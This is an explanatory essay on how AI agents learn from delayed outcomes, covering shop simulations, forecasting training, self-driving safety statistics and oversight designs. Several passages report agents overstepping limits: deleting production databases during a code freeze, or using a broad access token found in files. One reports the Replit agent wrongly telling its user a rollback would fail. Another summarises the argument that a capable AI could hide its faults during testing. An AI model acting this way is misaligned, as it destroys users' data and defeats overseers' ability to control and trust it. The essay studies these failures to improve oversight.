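The fixed buying rule never learns. It uses the last 14 days of sales, adjusted for empty shelves, to order enough from the cheapest supplier to cover customers' orders, the delivery time and another day and a half. Only three of the 16 models beat it on average, and none did so reliably. The scripted expert follows experienced wholesalers' habits, such as covering every customer from the first day.

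Some of this poor performance has little to do with delay. The nine models that Bansal and colleagues studied most closely all bought less produce than the fixed rule, by 5% to 42% by weight. Within each model, the runs that bought less also earned less. A buyer that regularly orders too little loses sales immediately, whether or not customers hold the shortages against it later.

### Diagnosis without action

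The nine models played 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the agent wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. In 12 (3.7%), it also extended cover to all six customers within three days of writing this. Grok 4.7 identified this cause in 26 quarters but never extended cover to all six within three days, and orders from its unprotected customers fell by more than 80%. The other eight models identified it in 43 quarters and extended cover in time in 12.

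Claude Opus 5.5 failed in a different way in one quarter. On Day 33, it attributed falling orders to weaker demand outside the shop, and it didn't switch on cover until Day 71.

The 3.7% figure makes the agents look worse than they were, because an agent that covers every customer on the first morning has nothing left to discover. GPT-6 Astra was covering 93.5% of its customers' items by Day 14. The notes and reasoning summaries also don't fully record why a model did something.

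Comparing the results with normal quarters tests for learning without relying on what the agents wrote. Claude Fable 5.1 increased its cover by 13.2 percentage points after Day 14 in the customer-loss version, but by 25.6 points in the normal version, where customers didn't react, so the first increase is not by itself evidence of learning. Across the nine models, cover rose by only 1.5 points more when customers reacted, and the difference wasn't clearly above zero for any single model. This test can't detect anything the agents learned in the first two weeks.

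The agents often ignored their own conclusions even when the consequences came quickly. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases where a model wrote down a numerical demand forecast. In 107 of them, the model stocked less than 60% of that forecast. After broccoli sold out seven days in a row, GPT-6 Astra noted the problem and planned "a modest increase" in its forecast. It then ran out of broccoli on nine of the next ten days.

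A longer record or a better memory wouldn't be enough for these agents, because they had sometimes already written the lesson in their notes.

### Practising the end of a quarter

Bansal and colleagues also tried to improve a smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B, by training it to copy successful agents, but this didn't work. They trained it on 65,235 actions from 44 profitable quarters, then had it take over from the original agent at Day 60 in 24 quarters. It stopped early in 17 of them because of formatting errors or overlong output, and it never beat the original agent's profit. A plausible reason is that Qwen had only the original models' actions to copy, because the public records leave out their private reasoning.

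They had more success with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, and a method that works as follows:

1. The simulator restores a recorded quarter to a morning between Day 60 and Day 85.
2. The model runs the business from there to the end of the quarter, four separate times.
3. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it ends with more profit than the original agent made, and 0 otherwise.
4. The training program strengthens the choices in the successful attempts.

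All the attempts share the same past and the same future luck, which removes most of the noise that would otherwise take 800 years to average out. But the reward still doesn't show which of the 5 to 30 mornings made the difference.

The researchers then tested the model on 12 quarters at a business not used in training. It lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 before training. The improvement of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly range from slightly worse results to an improvement of about $3,700 a quarter.

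The change in behaviour was clearer. The model switched off its customers' cover 5.8 times a quarter before training and once a quarter afterwards. It lost more than $10,000 in three of 12 quarters before training and in one of 12 afterwards. Yet the model recognised the effects of empty shelves in its reasoning about as often as before (84.7% before training and 85.6% after). Training seems to have made it act more consistently on effects it already recognised.

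Inconsistency can lose future business, as it did in the untrained model's worst quarter. One customer placed a normal order for onions after a partly short delivery. The model concluded from this single order that cover was a waste of money, and over two days it issued 31 instructions to switch cover off. The shortfalls that followed cost it an estimated $4,177 in future business.

However, the model didn't discover that short deliveries drive customers away. The researchers worked out rules from other businesses' records, and in this test they instructed the model, before and after training, to cover every customer from the first day. The experiment shows that practice can help a model stick to a rule about delayed effects, which is easier than finding the rule.

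Sticking to it also exposed another weakness. The trained model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. It did about 90% of that spending while wholesale offers it could afford went unused. In normal quarters, where cover brings much less benefit, the trained model lost $3,557 and Astra made $5,218. Profit from protecting customers depends on stock decisions the agent makes days earlier, so credit assignment has to include the whole chain of decisions.

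### How hindsight changes a verdict

A developer can ask a judge to score each action after the run is over, instead of giving one reward at the end. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such scores depend on what the judge has seen. Their main judge was JEV, a model that answers questions with scores or choices instead of text. It judged runs from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores.

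In one run, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. The table shows JEV's scores, from 0 to 1, for whether each action helped.

| Action | Only earlier steps visible | Immediate result also visible | Whole run visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
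| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Seeing the immediate result made JEV's first judgement worse, because the mug was now in the cabinet and that looked like progress. A short delivery that saves money on the day could mislead a shop manager in the same way. Hindsight corrected most of the mistake, but JEV still scored putting the mug away too early higher than walking to the microwave.

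These differences affected training. Liu and colleagues added JEV's scores to the usual reward for completing the task and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The trained model completed 78.3% of tasks when JEV judged each action from the earlier steps alone, and 82.9% when JEV saw the whole run. In an earlier study by other researchers, training on the final outcome alone gave 72.8%. JEV completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a judge can help train an agent to do tasks that the judge can't do.

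This is some evidence for both sides of the dispute about judging actions in advance, because judgements made without seeing the consequences helped, but less than judgements made afterwards. The question put to the judge also mattered. When Liu and colleagues asked JEV whether the task would succeed, instead of whether the action had helped, hindsight made the results worse than outcome rewards alone (69.3%). JEV gave nearly the same score to every action in a run, so its scores barely distinguished the actions that mattered from those that didn't.

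The runs lasted at most 30 actions, and the judge could read every action. A judge reviewing three months at a shop would have to sort through hundreds of decisions with an incomplete sales log.

### Learning from events that are already over

Developers don't always have to wait for real outcomes to train a model on them, because they can use the many past events whose outcomes are already known. If they hide everything published after a certain date from the model, it can forecast what happened next and get a score immediately.

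In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen3-32B. Their software took news articles published up to a given date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen in the following days or weeks, in areas such as politics and business. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determined the answers from later news. It was not given the forecasts, and the researchers dropped questions it couldn't answer with confidence. All the events happened after the period covered by Qwen's original training data, so Qwen couldn't have learned the answers from that data. The researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating such question-and-answer data.

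The reward for a forecast was its log score:

*reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This score penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecast of 90% gets −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 60% gets −0.51 or −0.92.

The model also can't gain by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. If the true chance is *q* and the model reports *p*, its average reward is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). The slope with respect to *p* is *q/p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* = *q*. So the honest forecast gets the highest average reward, even though each event either happens or doesn't.

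Qwen trained on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025, and both tests used later dates. The first test had 293 questions written by people on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the second had 500 that the software generated. The table shows Brier scores, the average of (*p* − *y*)². Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Model | Metaculus questions | Generated questions |
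|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| The same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 0.211 | 0.226 |

Asking the untrained model seven times barely helped, as expected if it made mostly the same errors each time. Training on outcomes helped a lot, though the untrained model was hardly better than a coin flip. Part of the improvement came from learning how confident to be. On the Metaculus questions, the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 0.22 to 0.10.

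A drawback of training on old events is that someone has to choose the evidence in advance, so the model learns to weigh the articles it receives but not to look for better ones.

### Forecasting tomorrow

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to forecast events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can leak the answers. At 8:00 every evening, the system gives an agent 500 questions that should have an answer by the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. The agent searches the web at least once per question and gives a probability. The system stores the agent's searches and forecasts. At 8:30 the following evening, it looks up the results, calculates the rewards and updates the model.

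The researchers trained three small open models this way for eight days and then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. However, the agents could read betting odds and other public forecasts during their searches, so they may have partly learned to find and repeat those forecasts.

FutureWorld shows that a training program can store a decision, wait, and attach the reward later. Even with a wait of only a day, the system discarded an average of 35.65% of the questions over five days because it couldn't find their answers in time. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes useful feedback. It could also bias what an agent learns. If a shop agent learned only from reactions that arrived by the next evening, it would learn from restaurants that complained but not from those that ordered less without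 complaining.

### The order that nobody placed

Both forecasting projects rely on the outcomes being "independent of the model", a condition that Turtel and colleagues mention in passing. A court reaches the same verdict whatever probability Qwen gives it, so a forecast made today about last year's verdict can be scored as if the model had made it last year.

The condition fails as soon as someone acts on the forecast. Suppose the shop agent predicts that few people will buy cherries, so it orders two crates and sells both. The forecast looks perfect, but it would have looked the same if customers had wanted ten crates, because the shop had only two to sell.

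For actions, the trouble goes deeper than misleading forecasts. Write *Y(a)* for the profit that follows action *a*. The effect of delivering an order in full instead of sending it short is:

*effect = Y(full) − Y(short)*

The shop can only do one of these on a given day. If it sends a short delivery, *Y(full)* never happens, and neither waiting longer nor checking past records will reveal it. So a developer can't simply use last year's records instead of waiting for the shop's outcomes. If the new agent chooses an action the old manager didn't take, the records don't show how it would have turned out.

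Sales records can sometimes be used to estimate how much more a shop could have sold. If a shop is open for 16 hours and sells four crates of broccoli in the first eight hours before running out, it could probably have sold about eight crates. The fixed buying rule in SMB Bench also corrects for empty shelves. But this kind of estimate requires sales data from hours when the product was in stock, so it can't be made for a product the shop has never stocked.

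Comparing customers it has treated differently can also help an agent learn. In one SMB Bench quarter, Gemini 4 Argon switched on cover for two of its six customers on Day 2. On Day 10, it noticed that those two were ordering as much as before, while orders from the other four had roughly halved. It covered the other four the same morning. This was the clearest case of learning that Bansal and colleagues found. If the agent had treated all six customers alike, a general fall in demand would have explained the drop equally well.

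In a real shop, such a comparison can mislead. A manager who is short of stock might cut deliveries to the smallest restaurants first, and small restaurants may be more likely to close anyway. The records would then make short deliveries look more harmful than they are. Choosing at random which customers get full deliveries would solve this, but the shop would have to send some customers short deliveries on purpose.

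A simulator avoids the dilemma because it can run the same day twice, which a real shop cannot do. Bansal and colleagues took 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written that it should restock a product after a bad week. The agents had raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the planned orders included, the business gained between 1.3% and 2.7% of its sales.

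### A real shop, a year on

Anthropic's office shop lost money in its first phase. In the second, according to *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded from San Francisco to New York and London.

Outcomes drove this improvement, but it is hard to say the agent learned from its losses, because people did the credit assignment. Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, looked at what had gone wrong and changed the set-up. They replaced the model with newer versions of Claude, rewrote its instructions, gave it a customer database and a better web browser, and made sure it could always see what it had paid for its stock.

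Even the people who made the changes couldn't say exactly which one had helped, because they made many at once and because the customers, Anthropic's own staff, had also grown tired of pestering the shop for discounts. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. People added this quick check after seeing outcomes that had arrived slowly.

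Another change was to add a second agent as chief executive to put pressure on the first. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which also cost the shop revenue, so an agent that looked only at discounts would have wrongly counted the change as a success. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the two agents had the same blind spots because they ran on the same model.

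Later reports on AI-run shops conflict. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after a year of the office machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." His company has an interest in that conclusion. It also runs a shop in San Francisco with a Claude-based manager called Luna. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a local reporter's account that Luna's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months. New shops often lose money at first, so this doesn't settle whether Luna learns from its results. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that when Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had forgotten the policy it had written itself. This is better evidence than the losses, because an agent that forgets its own rules will have trouble remembering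 a lesson over the months that some outcomes take to arrive.

### What simulated delays leave out

Real shops are too slow and too different from each other for careful experiments. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which each model runs a vending machine business five times, for a simulated year each time. Researchers could not repeat a year of trading at the office shop. They also need simulators to run identical businesses with and without a delayed effect.

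A failure in a simulator like SMB Bench is informative because the simulated customers react strongly and by a fixed rule. A model that misses such a regular effect will probably struggle with a weaker, less regular one. Real customers would give the agent one advantage, since they can explain themselves. A restaurant owner might call and say why the next order is smaller, whereas the agent in SMB Bench has only its business records.

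Success in a simulator is weaker evidence, because the researchers decide how large the delayed effects are and when they appear. Bansal and colleagues based shoppers' demand on public sales data and consulted wholesalers, but they themselves decided how customers would react to short deliveries. They also kept 18 of 42 candidate tasks, using several conditions, including that ignoring the delayed effect had to cost most of the businesses a noticeable amount and that a remedy had to exist. Those choices are sensible for a test of learning, but they prevent the benchmark from showing how often delayed effects matter in an ordinary business, or how often an agent could do anything about them.

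Three simulated weeks also pass as fast as the computer can run them, and the same model makes the decisions from start to finish. In the office shop, by contrast, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. When a consequence is slow to arrive in a real business, the agent that caused it may already have been replaced, and its successor can learn from the mistake only if it can work out what happened from the notes and records.

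## What waiting for outcomes costs, and when it is unsafe

An agent that learns from outcomes can repeat a mistake many times before anyone sees the first result, and by the time that result arrives, the model or the market may have changed. Some failures are so rare that a long record without one is weak evidence that they won't happen, and others do damage that later correction can't undo.

### Mistakes made while waiting

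Suppose the shop agent makes 200 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and each outcome shows after 30 days. The agent makes two wrong decisions a day, so it has made 60 before the first one comes to light:

*exposure = decisions per day × error rate × delay in days = 200 × 0.01 × 30 = 60*

Delayed feedback does the most harm when mistakes share a cause. If all 60 mistakes came from a belief that restaurants tolerate short deliveries, for example, correcting it after the first mistake would have prevented the other 59, but with a 30-day delay the correction comes too late to prevent any of them. If the mistakes have unrelated causes, faster feedback would have prevented few of them, because knowing why one order was wrong doesn't help with the next.

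Sixty wrong decisions is also a minimum, because the agent can rarely tell from one bad outcome what caused it. Suppose another 5% of the shop's decisions turn out badly by chance. That makes about ten bad outcomes a day, give or take three, so two more are hard to notice. The excess takes about ten days of outcomes to reach twice the normal variation, and by then the agent has made 80 wrong decisions. Such mistakes are low-stakes in Christiano's sense only if the shop can absorb all of them.

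Even a short delay in noticing a mistake can do harm if the agent works quickly. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds. The user had told it to change only a test copy, but it misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows feature that links one folder to another. If it deleted files at a steady rate, someone who noticed after one minute would have found about 28,000 gone.

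### One correction a year

If outcomes take a year, a developer who changes the agent must wait a year to see whether the change helped. After the first year, outcomes arrive every day, but each reflects how the agent behaved a year earlier. The developer can try many changes at once, but can build on the results only once a year.

Conditions also change while the agent waits for outcomes. Suppose each correction halves the agent's error rate, while new customers, prices and suppliers add two percentage points of errors a year. With one correction a year, the error rate eventually swings between 2% and 4%, and with monthly corrections, between about 0.17% and 0.33%. This gap persists however long the agent runs, because new errors appear as fast as corrections remove old ones. Models change too, as they did in Anthropic's office shop, so a year-old outcome may concern a model that nobody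 uses any more.

Slow feedback hurts most where ideas are easy to produce. kevinbdsouza, in *Keeping AI Scientist Agents Pointed at Reality*, calls the gap between how promising a line of research looks and how much anyone has checked it "validation debt". A laboratory may have the capacity to test five candidates properly while an AI agent proposes 500. If each round of five took three months, testing them all would take 25 years. So the laboratory has to choose candidates by some quicker measure, and it can spend months on one before the results show that the measure was poor.

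The wait that Silver and Sutton hope will slow AI self-improvement also slows the discovery of an agent's faults.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a failure happens on average once in *N* trials. The chance of getting through *n* trials without one is:

*(1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n/N)*

This falls to 5% when *n* is *N* ln 20, or about 3*N*. So to show with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in *N* trials, you need about 3*N* trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, you need about 4.7*N* trials in total.

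To show that the shop agent loses a major customer less than once in 1,000 decisions, the shop would need 3,000 decisions without such a loss. The agent makes that many in 15 days, and the last outcome arrives 30 days later. If a disaster must happen less than once in a million decisions, showing that the same agent meets that limit would take 41 years.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would therefore have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

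A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, so measuring its death rate takes far longer. The table shows how many miles the fleet must drive to provide each of three kinds of evidence at 95% confidence. The last row also assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
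| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe before release by test-driving alone.

Their calculation is based only on a car's mileage. A safety researcher objected to this in a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, because engineers already have reasons for confidence and the driving adds to them. Suppose they think it 90% likely that the car almost never fails and 10% likely that it fails once in *N* miles. After 0.75*N* miles without a failure, they can be 95% sure that it almost never fails. If they had started at 50%, they would have needed 2.9*N* miles. The lower mileage is enough only if the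 original 90% was justified, and the researcher accepts that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

### What 271 million miles established

Ten years after that report, one company has driven enough miles to compare its cars' safety with that of human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers over the same distance.

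The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied an earlier 50 million of these miles. It found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

This is strong evidence about injuries on city streets, more convincing than any simulation or expert opinion could have been. The effect on deaths is still unknown. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a fleet with no deaths would fall just short of 95% confidence that it was safer. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

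Waymo could collect most of this evidence only after release, so it had to use other evidence, including simulations, to decide that its cars were ready. Its passengers and other road users bore the risk while the cars drove those miles.

Waymo also pools the crashes of all its software versions, because splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for each. The pooled record supports confidence in how the company develops its software, but it's weaker evidence about the current version.

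### Where the record did not reach

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars had driven too little on them. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars near Phoenix drove past warning signs into closed construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area.

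Waymo then stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 driving systems. The recall notice, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), warned that a car could enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. One possible cause was that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). In November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the regulator's finding of an "imminent hazard". Waymo also paused freeway rides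 in the rest of the country.

These outcomes were known quickly, because a car in a construction zone is an obvious error. The first case came eight days before the next five. Finding a correction took months, and the one Waymo put in place after May did not prevent similar errors in November. All the cars run closely related software, so a fault in one car is probably present in many others.

The 3*N* rule holds only if future trials resemble past ones. No amount of city driving can rule out a fault that appears only where workers have closed a freeway lane. Waymo had run into unexpected faults before the freeway ones. As Parks notes in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, it had already recalled its software over problems with flooded roads and with stopped school buses.

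### When the damage is already done

Unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which a reader can ignore, an agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database. AI Incident Database's *Replit* records that this happened during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to the agent not to change anything. The agent had all the information it needed to avoid the deletion before it acted, and it could learn the outcome only after the data were gone. Even then, it wrongly told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself.

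A similar accident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in April 2026. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a problem with its login details during a routine task. It searched the company's files, found an access token with broad permissions, and sent a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Railway's system did not require confirmation. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the live database and its backups were gone in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

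Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that when Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed and skipped verification, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is some support for the view that models have the information they need to correct themselves, since the agent could apply the rules to its own action once asked. But by then it also had information about the command's outcome, so its reply doesn't prove that a review beforehand would have stopped the command.

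The deleted data was recoverable in both cases. Railway said it recovered PocketOS's data and added a delay to deletions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while carrying out a request to renumber pages. Cross reports that the files survived only in Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach.

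A television production may have been less lucky. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season and months of work. Whether a deletion can be undone depends less on the command than on whether a copy exists somewhere the agent can't delete it.

Rewarding outcomes can encourage the guessing that leads to such accidents. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of AgentBench, which scores database tasks by comparing the final table with the correct one. An agent that guesses the right record gets the same score as one that checks first. If guessing causes a disaster once in 1,000 attempts, training on outcomes still rewards it in the other 999.

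### When there is no second try

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers the most extreme case of this problem, events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People manage most dangers by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Bostrom argued that this cannot work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it or no way to recover, so people have to foresee such events and pay to prevent them. The fact that none has happened yet is little evidence that the risk is low, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included human extinction.

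The 3*N* rule strengthens his point. Suppose a system causes an unrecoverable catastrophe once in *N* uses on average. If people ran it 3*N* times to test whether it was safer than that, they would have a 95% chance of causing one.

Developers can learn from smaller failures, simulations and staged releases without waiting for a catastrophe. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in, but they expect uncertainty to remain even then.

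Smaller failures are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Americans reported about 70 road injuries for every death in 2013, which is why the table shows far fewer miles needed for injuries than for deaths. Near misses provide evidence even sooner. California's regulator based its order on cars entering construction zones, without waiting for one to hit a worker.

But small failures predict large ones only if they have the same causes. A self-driving car could be very good at avoiding collisions in town and still drive into a road crew at freeway speed.

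Someone also has to act on the warning. After its accident, Replit separated its development databases from live ones and improved its rollback system. These changes protected its own customers, but the same weakness remained elsewhere. Nine months later, PocketOS lost its database through an agent and servers that weren't Replit's.

Simulation lets developers study disasters without causing them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful because Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to provide such evidence about deaths. However, all of those crashes began with human drivers, and human mistakes are a poor guide to mistakes that only software makes, such as seven cars driving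 between the same kind of cones on one day.

For software agents, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite ToolEmu (2024), in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. Even the safest agent tested failed in 23.9% of cases. Because the tools were simulated, failures such as deleted data and financial losses harmed nobody. Those agents are now old, but the method still works for dangers that a designer thinks to include.

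Staged release can also reveal dangers nobody thought of, while keeping the damage small. Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas when it paused them in November, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one new release in 100 has a fault that would be catastrophic in full use. If a developer puts out 100 releases without trials, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If the developer runs small trials first and they reveal 90% of such faults in time, the chance falls to about 10%. That may be low enough when the fault would wipe a database that has a spare copy, but few people would accept a 10% risk of an event that allows no second try.

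The calculation also assumes that the fault shows up in the trial. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a capable AI whose goals conflict with its makers' would have a reason to behave as well during testing as a well-meaning one. Byrnes expects the same of agents that plan well enough. If such an agent recognises the trial and hides its fault, the share of faults that trials reveal drops from 90% to zero, and the risk returns to 63%.

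## How to oversee an agent while its outcomes are pending

Until an outcome arrives, a person, a program or another model has to judge whether the agent may go ahead. MONA and process supervision use such judgements to train an agent, but the judgements can also limit what a trained agent may do at work. A person can't judge everything. If the shop agent makes 200 decisions a day and its manager spends two minutes on each, reviewing them all takes nearly seven hours, so the shop has to choose which decisions are worth the manager's time.

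### Sorting decisions by delay and reversibility

That choice depends mostly on how soon the outcome shows and whether the shop can undo the action. The table suggests what to do in each case.

| Outcome shows | Can the shop undo it? | The agent alone | Needs approval | Record for later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a day | Yes, such as a price change | Acts, then corrects itself from the result | Only changes above a set limit | The action and its result |
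| Within a day | No, such as deleting old accounts | Prepares the action and checks what it would affect | Every such action | What the agent checked and who approved it |
| After weeks | Yes, such as a new delivery day | Tries it with a few customers | Extending it to everyone before the first results | The expected result and a date to check it |
| After weeks | No, such as ending a supplier's contract | Gathers evidence and sets out the options | The decision itself | The agent's forecast, the manager's forecast and their reasons |

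A single short delivery looks reversible, because the agent can apologise and send the rest the next morning, but sixty of them before the first restaurant has reacted are not, because customers who leave may not return. So the shop needs a limit on how many similar decisions can await their outcomes at once, as well as rules for single decisions. For example, the agent might be allowed to send short deliveries to two of its six customers, but need permission to add a third until it has seen a month of orders from the first two. This also leaves other customers to compare those two with.

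The last column records forecasts in writing because people often misremember what they expected. If the restaurant leaves in March, the manager can look up whether the agent had put the risk at 2% or 40% in January. Managers who also write down a forecast before approving an action can later check how accurate their own forecasts are.

The agent shouldn't decide which row an action belongs in, since an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge how serious it is. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that the organisation attach the approval rules to specific tools. The delete command would then always need approval, even if the agent thought the deletion was routine.

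### Pausing when something is missing

Asking a person also has a cost. If *p* is the chance that an action is wrong, *L* is the loss it would cause and *c* is the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when:

*p × L > c*

Suppose a wrong payment would cost the shop $2,000, and asking the manager a question costs $5 of their time. The agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 0.25%. For a lettuce order that could lose $50, it should ask only if the chance is above 10%. This assumes that the manager would catch the mistake and that the agent knows how likely a mistake is. Often it doesn't, because models give some wrong answers as consistently as right ones.

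Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian therefore don't rely on the agent's confidence. In their framework, a program pauses the agent when a specific requirement of its next action is missing:

- **A missing input.** A manager asks for a bonus for Sarah without saying which Sarah or how much. The agent asks for exactly those details.
- **An unconfirmed state.** The agent can't tell whether its last order went through. It checks in a limited way, then hands the matter to a person if it still can't tell.
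- **A missing authorisation.** The next step would create a commitment that nobody has clearly approved. The agent describes the step and asks for approval.

The program also records each pause and its reason, so that people can review them later.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested whether seven models would stop when something required was missing in simulated personnel and computer administration jobs. Something was missing in 120 hazardous scenarios, and the user had supplied everything in 24 safe ones. On its own, GPT-4o stopped in 53% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 79% of the safe ones. With written instructions to pause when necessary, it stopped in 83% of the hazardous scenarios but completed only one of the 24 safe ones, because it kept asking for permission it already had. When a program intercepted its tool calls and checked the requirements, it stopped in 90% of the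 hazardous scenarios and completed 92% of the safe ones.

With the program, each of the seven models stopped in 87.5–91% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 75–92% of the safe ones. The safe-scenario figures are rough because each scenario counts for about four percentage points. Written instructions worked better for some models than for GPT-4o. Both Gemini models, for instance, became safer and completed more of the safe scenarios.

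Such checks wouldn't have caught the shop agent's most expensive mistake, which is sending short deliveries on the false assumption that restaurants don't mind. The agent has every input it needs, the correct stock levels, and permission to fill orders, and it doesn't treat the assumption as uncertain.

### Adjusting caution from observed losses

An overseer can also use the outcomes that have arrived to decide how cautious the agent should be about the rest. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, present a method that does this automatically:

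1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score *U(a)* for how useful it seems. One of them is a fallback *a₀*, such as doing nothing, which the method assumes to be harmless.
2. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, also score each action. The penalty *Δ(a)* adds up how far each overseer's score for the action is from its score for the fallback.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest *U(a) − λΔ(a)*, where *λ* is its level of caution.
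4. When the loss *ℓ* from an action becomes known, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program updates the caution:

*new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)*

Here *α* is the average loss the designers will accept, and *η* sets the size of the adjustments. With *α* = 0.05 and *η* = 0.3, a fully harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one fully harmful one, so the level of caution settles where about one action in 20 does harm.

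The penalty grows with any difference from the fallback, so the method heavily penalizes even an action that every overseer considers much better than doing nothing.

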